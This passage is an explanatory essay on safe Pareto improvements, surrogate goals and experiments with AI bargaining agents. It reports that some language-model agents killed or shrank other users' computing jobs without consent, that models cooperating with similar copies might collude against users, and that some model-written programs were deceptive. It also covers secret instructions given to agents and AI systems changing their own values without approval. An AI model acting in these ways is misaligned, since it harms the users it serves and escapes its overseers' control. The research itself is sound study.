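The conclusion that everyone gains assumes that removing the hopeless actions doesn't change how people play, and that people play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither assumption requires predicting which equilibrium the players will choose, or whether they will reach one at all, which is the main attraction of the approach. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because labels can affect which option stands out. A commission might well be bolder with flags than with soldiers, regardless of its instructions.

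### Chicken with a way to concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a token game instead of representatives. Each player privately writes down a word, and both reveal their words at the same time. The players have committed in advance to act in the real game according to the words revealed, which otherwise have no effect.

Their example is Chicken with an extra action, Concede, for Player 2. Player 1's payoff comes first:

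| | 2 dares | 2 swerves | 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so the first step removes Concede and leaves plain Chicken. But conceding creates a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome creates more than 6. With binding commitments and payments, the players can share the extra:

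| Words revealed | Payoffs in Chicken | What the players do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. In the randomising equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six, but the average payoff rises from 8/3 to 23/6. Two overconfident players who both write "Dare" expect to lose 2 each instead of 9.

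A player who is certain that the other will swerve expects 5 with or without the token game, so they have no reason to refuse it. They would refuse an ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets to dare, because it would give each player 3 on average.

Some risk of a real collision has to remain, because if both players could write "Dare" without harm, daring would always be the better choice and they would no longer be playing Chicken. As long as both players' payoffs follow the same formula, −2 is the best they can do. With a multiplier below 0.5, keeping the winner's payoff at 5 or more would require a total above 8, which is more than the game allows.

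### Burning, paying and betting

Side payments can create an SPI even when there is no spare action like Concede. Suppose that in plain Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring when Player 2 swerves. The players can then move each of Player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6 and leave Player 2's unchanged. If the words are "Swerve, Dare", for example, Player 1 actually dares and Player 2 swerves, so they get 6 and 1. Player 1 then pays Player 2 4, which leaves them with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5. Only Player 1 gains, so Player 2 has no reason to support or oppose the arrangement.

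Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that payments always make an SPI possible if none of the outcomes left after the first step reaches the highest total payoff in the game. If some do reach it, payments make an SPI possible only if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must also be the player's highest or lowest, and the player must have more than one possible payoff. Plain Chicken fails this test because three of its outcomes share the highest total, 6, and neither player gets the same payoff in all three.

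Burning utility, or deliberately destroying value, can help to preserve a game's structure. In one example, an SPI has to raise Player 1's payoff in some outcome from 4 to 5 while Player 2's stays at 0. No available outcome helps Player 1 without also helping Player 2, so the players choose an outcome that gives both of them 5, and Player 2 destroys all of its own 5. In two-player games where a plain token game can't produce an SPI, burning can benefit only one of the players.

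An outside bettor makes an SPI possible even in plain Chicken. The players commit that if both write "Dare", they will both swerve, get 3 each, and then each pay 12 to the holder of a security they sold before playing. That leaves them with −9 each, just as in a collision. A bettor who expects the randomising equilibrium gives "Dare, Dare" a probability of 1/36, so the security's payout of 24 is worth 2/3. If the bettor pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows.

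The scheme requires that the bettor cannot influence the players. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not learn the price until they have played, in case it changes what they expect of each other. Under these conditions, some SPI exists in nearly every game where the players' interests are not directly opposed. The mathematics also assumes that players can transfer any amount of value without loss. That assumption is hard to meet in the cases that worry Oesterheld most. A government that had avoided a nuclear war by promising an equally painful payment would have a strong reason to default.

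Two other papers extend the theory. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld) studies SPIs that rest on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. This is closer to how contracts work between people, who can't read each other's code. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game others will play, such as a market designer. The designer can compare two games through a chain of intermediate ones. For example, if removing a hopeless action from game A gives game B, and B has the same structure as game C, then each outcome of A corresponds to one of C. Given arbitrary assumptions about which games correspond, deciding whether one game is an SPI on another is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Under natural assumptions, including the two behind the definition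 above, simple chaining efficiently finds every SPI that follows from them.

### Would the players go along with it?

Players often have more than one safe Pareto improvement (SPI) available, and they may disagree about which to adopt. If both countries plant a flag, they could split the territory or one could take all of it, and both countries may prefer either outcome to war. Filan suspected that this brings back the original problem, since a country could threaten war to get the SPI it prefers. Oesterheld conceded that in some games SPIs achieve nothing for this reason. He is more hopeful about games where conflict is worse for both sides than any efficient agreement.

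Oesterheld compared choosing a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) with two founders dividing the shares of a startup. A founder who would join for as little as 20%, and asks for only that, gains nothing from the deal and so has a reason to risk asking for more. A country that lets the other side choose the SPI still avoids the war, which may be worth far more than the territory. Filan still thought the choice looked like a bargaining problem. Oesterheld's reply shows that each side can be generous and still benefit, but a side that expects generosity from the other may still hold out for the SPI it prefers.

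Another objection, from Vojta Kovařík, who has written with Oesterheld, is that the theory assumes representatives bargain the same way whether or not SPIs are available, but people may choose different representatives when they are. Oesterheld accepts this as a limitation. If there are ten AI agents on the market and you know that any threat will hit your dummy account, you have a reason to hire the agent least likely to give in. The other side can foresee this and refuse to accept the SPI. He thinks the scheme can still work where the other side can observe which agent you would have used without an SPI. For example, you might have used the same agent for years in dealings where no SPI was possible, and then use it again.

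DiGiovanni separates two standards that a wary counterpart might apply. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the counterpart declined the SPI. The stricter one requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the counterpart would decline. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the counterpart accepts the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the counterpart would decline, meets only the weaker standard. It is unsettled which standard matters. Oesterheld has worried about something like a failure to meet the stricter one. If people spend years training their AI systems differently because they expect surrogate goals to protect them, the default has already shifted. He therefore thinks surrogate goals should come before other bargaining commitments.

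Secret instructions would also undo the scheme. You could announce that your agent cares about the dummy account and privately tell it to ignore threats against that account. Oesterheld says one has to assume this is impossible. In practice, the other side would need a way to inspect what your agent has been told and trained to do.

Some decision theorists doubt that ideal agents would need commitment devices. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in, so it could refuse threats without binding itself beforehand. DiGiovanni sets this issue aside and counts the resolve to follow an updateless decision theory as a commitment. Two updateless agents could still choose policies that clash, because the theory doesn't determine which policy is best when there are several equilibria.

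Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification. The theorems compare an SPI only with the default instructions. A player might do even better with a third option, such as telling the representative to be tougher. So the theorems show that everyone should prefer the SPI to the default, but not that a rational player would choose it.

### Players who have beliefs about each other

The original theory suits players who can't put probabilities on how their representatives will behave. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines what players would do if they had such probabilities and maximised their expected payoff. The players submit programs that can renegotiate, each containing an ordinary program as its default. When two renegotiating programs meet, they compute what their defaults would do. If the result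 is bad for both and they propose the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise they stick to their defaults.

In one of their examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both principals get 0. Two assistants that each insist on their principal's favourite will fail to agree, but two that renegotiate could fall back on the third slot.

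Renegotiation only changes the outcome when both programs agree on an improvement, so a player loses nothing by being open to it if nobody punishes that openness. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating treats a renegotiating opponent exactly as it would have treated that opponent's default. Under this assumption, each player does at least as well in expectation with a renegotiating program, whatever else they believe.

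The players still have to propose the same improvement. To make this easier, the programs can announce sets of outcomes they would accept and choose one from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other program, because always offering a modest fallback might displace a better deal. Under a similar no-punishment assumption, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always have programs that they like at least as well as any others and that guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. This minimum is 1 in both the scheduling game and Chicken, where it is the payoff from swerving against someone who dares. Two Chicken players who would have collided therefore get at least 1 each instead of −9. Offering this much is safe because the opponent gets no more from it than from giving in completely, and so has no reason to bargain harder. The players might not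 get more than this minimum.

This is the best answer so far to the problem of choosing among SPIs, and it also narrows Oesterheld's gap, because the improvement holds relative to any programs the players start with. The result depends heavily on the no-punishment assumptions, though, and DiGiovanni has since listed reasons to question them. Agents might judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. He also thinks the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. The proofs also assume that players choose their programs simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents.

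### CLR's research agenda

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. He worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, will accidentally rule SPIs out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. Developers may disagree, since they have good reason to avoid an AI that can decide for itself when its values may change.

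Oesterheld gave significant input on CLR's planned work on SPIs, though he does not necessarily endorse all of it. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or make obvious mistakes when they reason about SPIs. It also plans theoretical work on when agents would individually choose an SPI and what could rule one out. It hopes to turn the results into a checklist of warning signs and a short case to present to AI companies, with historical precedents such as single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies.

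The remaining strand is preparing for AI to take over the research. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, but were useful for some tasks. CLR is building a benchmark to track which parts of the work it can hand over to AI. By default, it will keep the benchmark private and not offer it to AI companies as a training target, because better general conceptual reasoning could also be used for harm.

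## What experiments with learning agents and language models show

Theorems about ideal players don't show how trained AI systems behave when they interact. Researchers have studied this with small learning agents and, more recently, with language models. Some experiments test whether the problem is real, and others test the remedies.

### When separately trained agents meet

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues tested Torges's worry about clashing standards of fairness. Several of them worked at CLR, and Oesterheld was not involved. The team trained pairs of agents in four games, then matched agents from different training runs, as if two companies had built them separately.

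Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two have several, and the players prefer different ones. The simpler one is a repeated version of Torges's two concert-goers example. In the other, two agents earn the most in total by always collecting shared coins together, but one of them benefits more. An agent that cares about equality will expect the other to let the disadvantaged player take an extra coin now and then.

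In the first two games, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the coin game, some agents classified the other agent's attempt at a fair split as cheating and punished it. Agents trained with one method that used no explicit standard of fairness coordinated well with their training partners, but agents from different runs settled on different concerts, so they often failed to meet when paired with each other.

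Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. If the opponent was just following a different standard, the agent picked again from its own set, and it punished only real cheating. Coordination failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. Owners therefore face a choice much like the one between swerving and daring in Chicken, because a flexible agent helps avoid failure but a stubborn one can get a better deal.

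The study is good evidence that agents which cooperate well in training can fail to cooperate with agents they didn't train with. We can't infer much from it about how often this would happen, because the researchers chose the games and, in most of the tests, the conflicting standards. They also let each agent know the other's payoffs, which real negotiators usually don't know.

Language models might do better, since they all learn from much the same human writing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users share something scarce. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

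| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, users shared a food order or a booking, and one made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team.

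Most of these failures don't look like bargaining failures. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order was nearly always sent the special request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time when it ordered. There was also some real conflict. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the aggressive agents may have been doing some of the prioritising that the others didn't.

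Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message each other and 70% of the time when they could. Both groups could read shared patient notes.

Simple fixes often closed the gap. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success in the clinic from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. When the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. If the agents had been holding out for incompatible demands, reading their messages would probably not have helped this much. The study therefore supports the general claim that giving everyone their own agent can hurt the group, but only weakly supports Oesterheld's more specific worry about bargaining. However, Paliskara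 and colleagues point out that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have nobody to appoint a team leader or write common instructions. The same would be true of rival governments.

### Cooperation between similar agents

One of Oesterheld's proposed remedies needs much less transparency than a program game. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), each player submits a policy that receives only a number measuring how differently the two policies make the decision at hand.

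His usual Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting adds 1 to your own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's, shows how this can work. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it receives is no larger than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and each get 3.

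Suppose you lower your threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. The gap is now x, so the other player defects with probability x. You defect with probability 2x, because the difference has gone up by x and your threshold has gone down by x. Your expected payoff is:

2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x

You lose x by trying to exploit the other player. You lose even more if you lower the threshold further, and raising it only makes the other player defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so are always defecting and any other threshold between 0 and 1 that both players share.

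Oesterheld and his co-authors proved a folk theorem for this setting. With a suitable measure of difference, players can reach every outcome that full transparency would allow, including lopsided ones. The measure in the proof is rather artificial, since it equals 0 for the intended pair of policies and 1 if either player submits anything else.

A second theorem rules out lopsided outcomes under four conditions:

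- The game is symmetric, and each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff.
- The measure treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- A player can choose any behaviour while looking about as different from the opponent as possible.

Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Few methods make equilibrium selection easier, but this one does. However, Chicken fails the first condition, because the effect of daring depends on what the other player does. So does any dispute between unequal parties, the kind that worries Oesterheld most.

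The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In its more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to approximate. Full cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −5. The two networks were trained in turn, each to maximise its own payoff against the other. In 26 runs from a random start, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents benefits a network only if its opponent already does the same, and the networks were unlikely to reach this arrangement by chance.

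The researchers then added a pre-training stage in which each network practised against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones. They cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly unlearned some of this cooperation once they started adjusting to each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all runs was −2.77, which preserved a little over half of the possible gain.

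The researchers also tried opponent-shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. This sometimes produced cooperation without pre-training, but success depended heavily on the random starting point. Even with settings that had looked promising, at most about 12 of 20 repeat runs ended better than mutual defection.

### Similarity scores and Newcomb-like questions

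The 2023 theory assumes the players can trust the number they see. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) examined how language models respond to such a number and where it might come from. The study came partly from FOCAL, though Oesterheld was not an author. Nine models, several of them small, played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player.

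When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the total, so the cooperation seems strategic.

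Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning by supposing that if you switch actions, the other player switches too with probability b. In Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection gains you 1 but loses you 3b on average, so you should keep cooperating if b is above 1/3. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the threshold is 1/2, somewhat below the point at which most models fully cooperated.

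Most of the models were not very critical of the score. Some cooperated even when told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these scores as noise. Someone could exploit this lack of scrutiny by giving an agent a made-up score. When the models judged similarity themselves, they often gave high ratings to models whose answers differed a lot from their own.

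The researchers also had the models play each other using real scores. The models got about 72% of the gain from full cooperation when the scores were based on agreement on personality or moral questions, and almost none when they were based on a very hard exam. The higher figure probably isn't good news, because the theory requires similarity in how the agents make the decision at hand, and two agents can agree on a personality test and still treat each other differently. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

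How a model responds to similarity depends partly on its decision theory. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, in line with causal decision theory. Models that cooperated often treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent would do, as evidential decision theory recommends. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and his co-authors with first establishing, in 2025, that more capable models tend to favour the evidential view. Anthropic later found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, future models may cooperate more readily with their copies, which could also make it easier to collude against their users.

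### Learning to write programs

Full transparency doesn't make cooperation easy to learn either. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* discusses 2020 work in which Hutter trained programs based on Oesterheld's simulation design, with only a few numbers to learn. Programs that only adjusted to each other failed to reach the cooperative equilibria, but opponent-shaping led to mutual cooperation.

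In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write whole programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations, and tested how well the models could predict what other programs would do. Some of the resulting programs cooperated, some just maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Deceptive programs are a problem for the whole approach because reading an opponent's code only helps if you understand it.

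### How often safe Pareto improvements exist

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) don't require agents to learn cooperation from scratch, but not every game has one. To see how common they are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For each method, they computed the best available SPI and how much it added to the players' combined payoff. They assumed that all outcomes left after removing hopeless actions were equally likely.

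| Method | Games with an SPI | With a stronger dominance rule | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% | 0.050 |
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 8.5% | 0.042 |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 13.5% | 0.046 |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 16.4% | 0.049 |
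| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% | 0.151 |

The average gains are for the ordinary rule, which compares only single actions. The stronger rule also removes actions that always do worse than some random mixture of others. The paper reports that this raises how often SPIs exist by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, though the highest figure in its detailed results is 54.1%.

Token games with payments find SPIs far more often than any other method, but 71% of the SPIs they produce can benefit only one player. Payments also make it harder to agree on an SPI. Among games where both players could gain from new instructions to their representatives, the players preferred different SPIs in 3% of cases without payments and 61% with them. For token games, payments raised the figure from 39% to 63%. Payments also reduced the average amount players could gain under the other side's favourite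 SPI. These results give some support to Filan's suspicion that choosing an SPI is a bargaining problem of its own, at least for the methods that find SPIs most often.

These percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence about real disputes. In a random game, an outcome that is disastrous for one player is no more likely than any other to be disastrous for the other player, whereas in a war both sides usually lose. Random payoffs also almost never produce ties. If two countries are dividing a territory, many peaceful divisions may have the same total value, and ties of this kind stop payments from producing an SPI in plain Chicken. Real players also don't choose among the remaining outcomes at random, so the average gains could be much too high or too low.

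### Giving language models surrogate goals

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build one kind of SPI into AI agents. They wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money, which does the owner no harm.

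They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and some examples of how to recognise surrogate threats.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it used to respond to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** The model first checks for a surrogate threat and then rewrites it as an ordinary one. In a fresh conversation, it responds to the rewritten version.
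- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** This is the same, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, which would defeat the purpose.

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. The rates matched most closely with fine-tuning, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5. The three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable for the three-step method.

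A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the agent does. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 if it didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, the three-step method looks best.

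By default, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write instructions to correct both problems before the experiment could start, so the results show that a model can copy a given way of responding to threats, whether or not that way is sensible.

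The experiment included no threatener, so it did not test whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats. An outsider might find the three-step method easier to inspect than a fine-tuned network because ordinary code controls the steps, but they would still need to know that the owner was running that code. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business threatened with negative ads could prepare a positive campaign to limit the damage, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be when the threat is to burn money.
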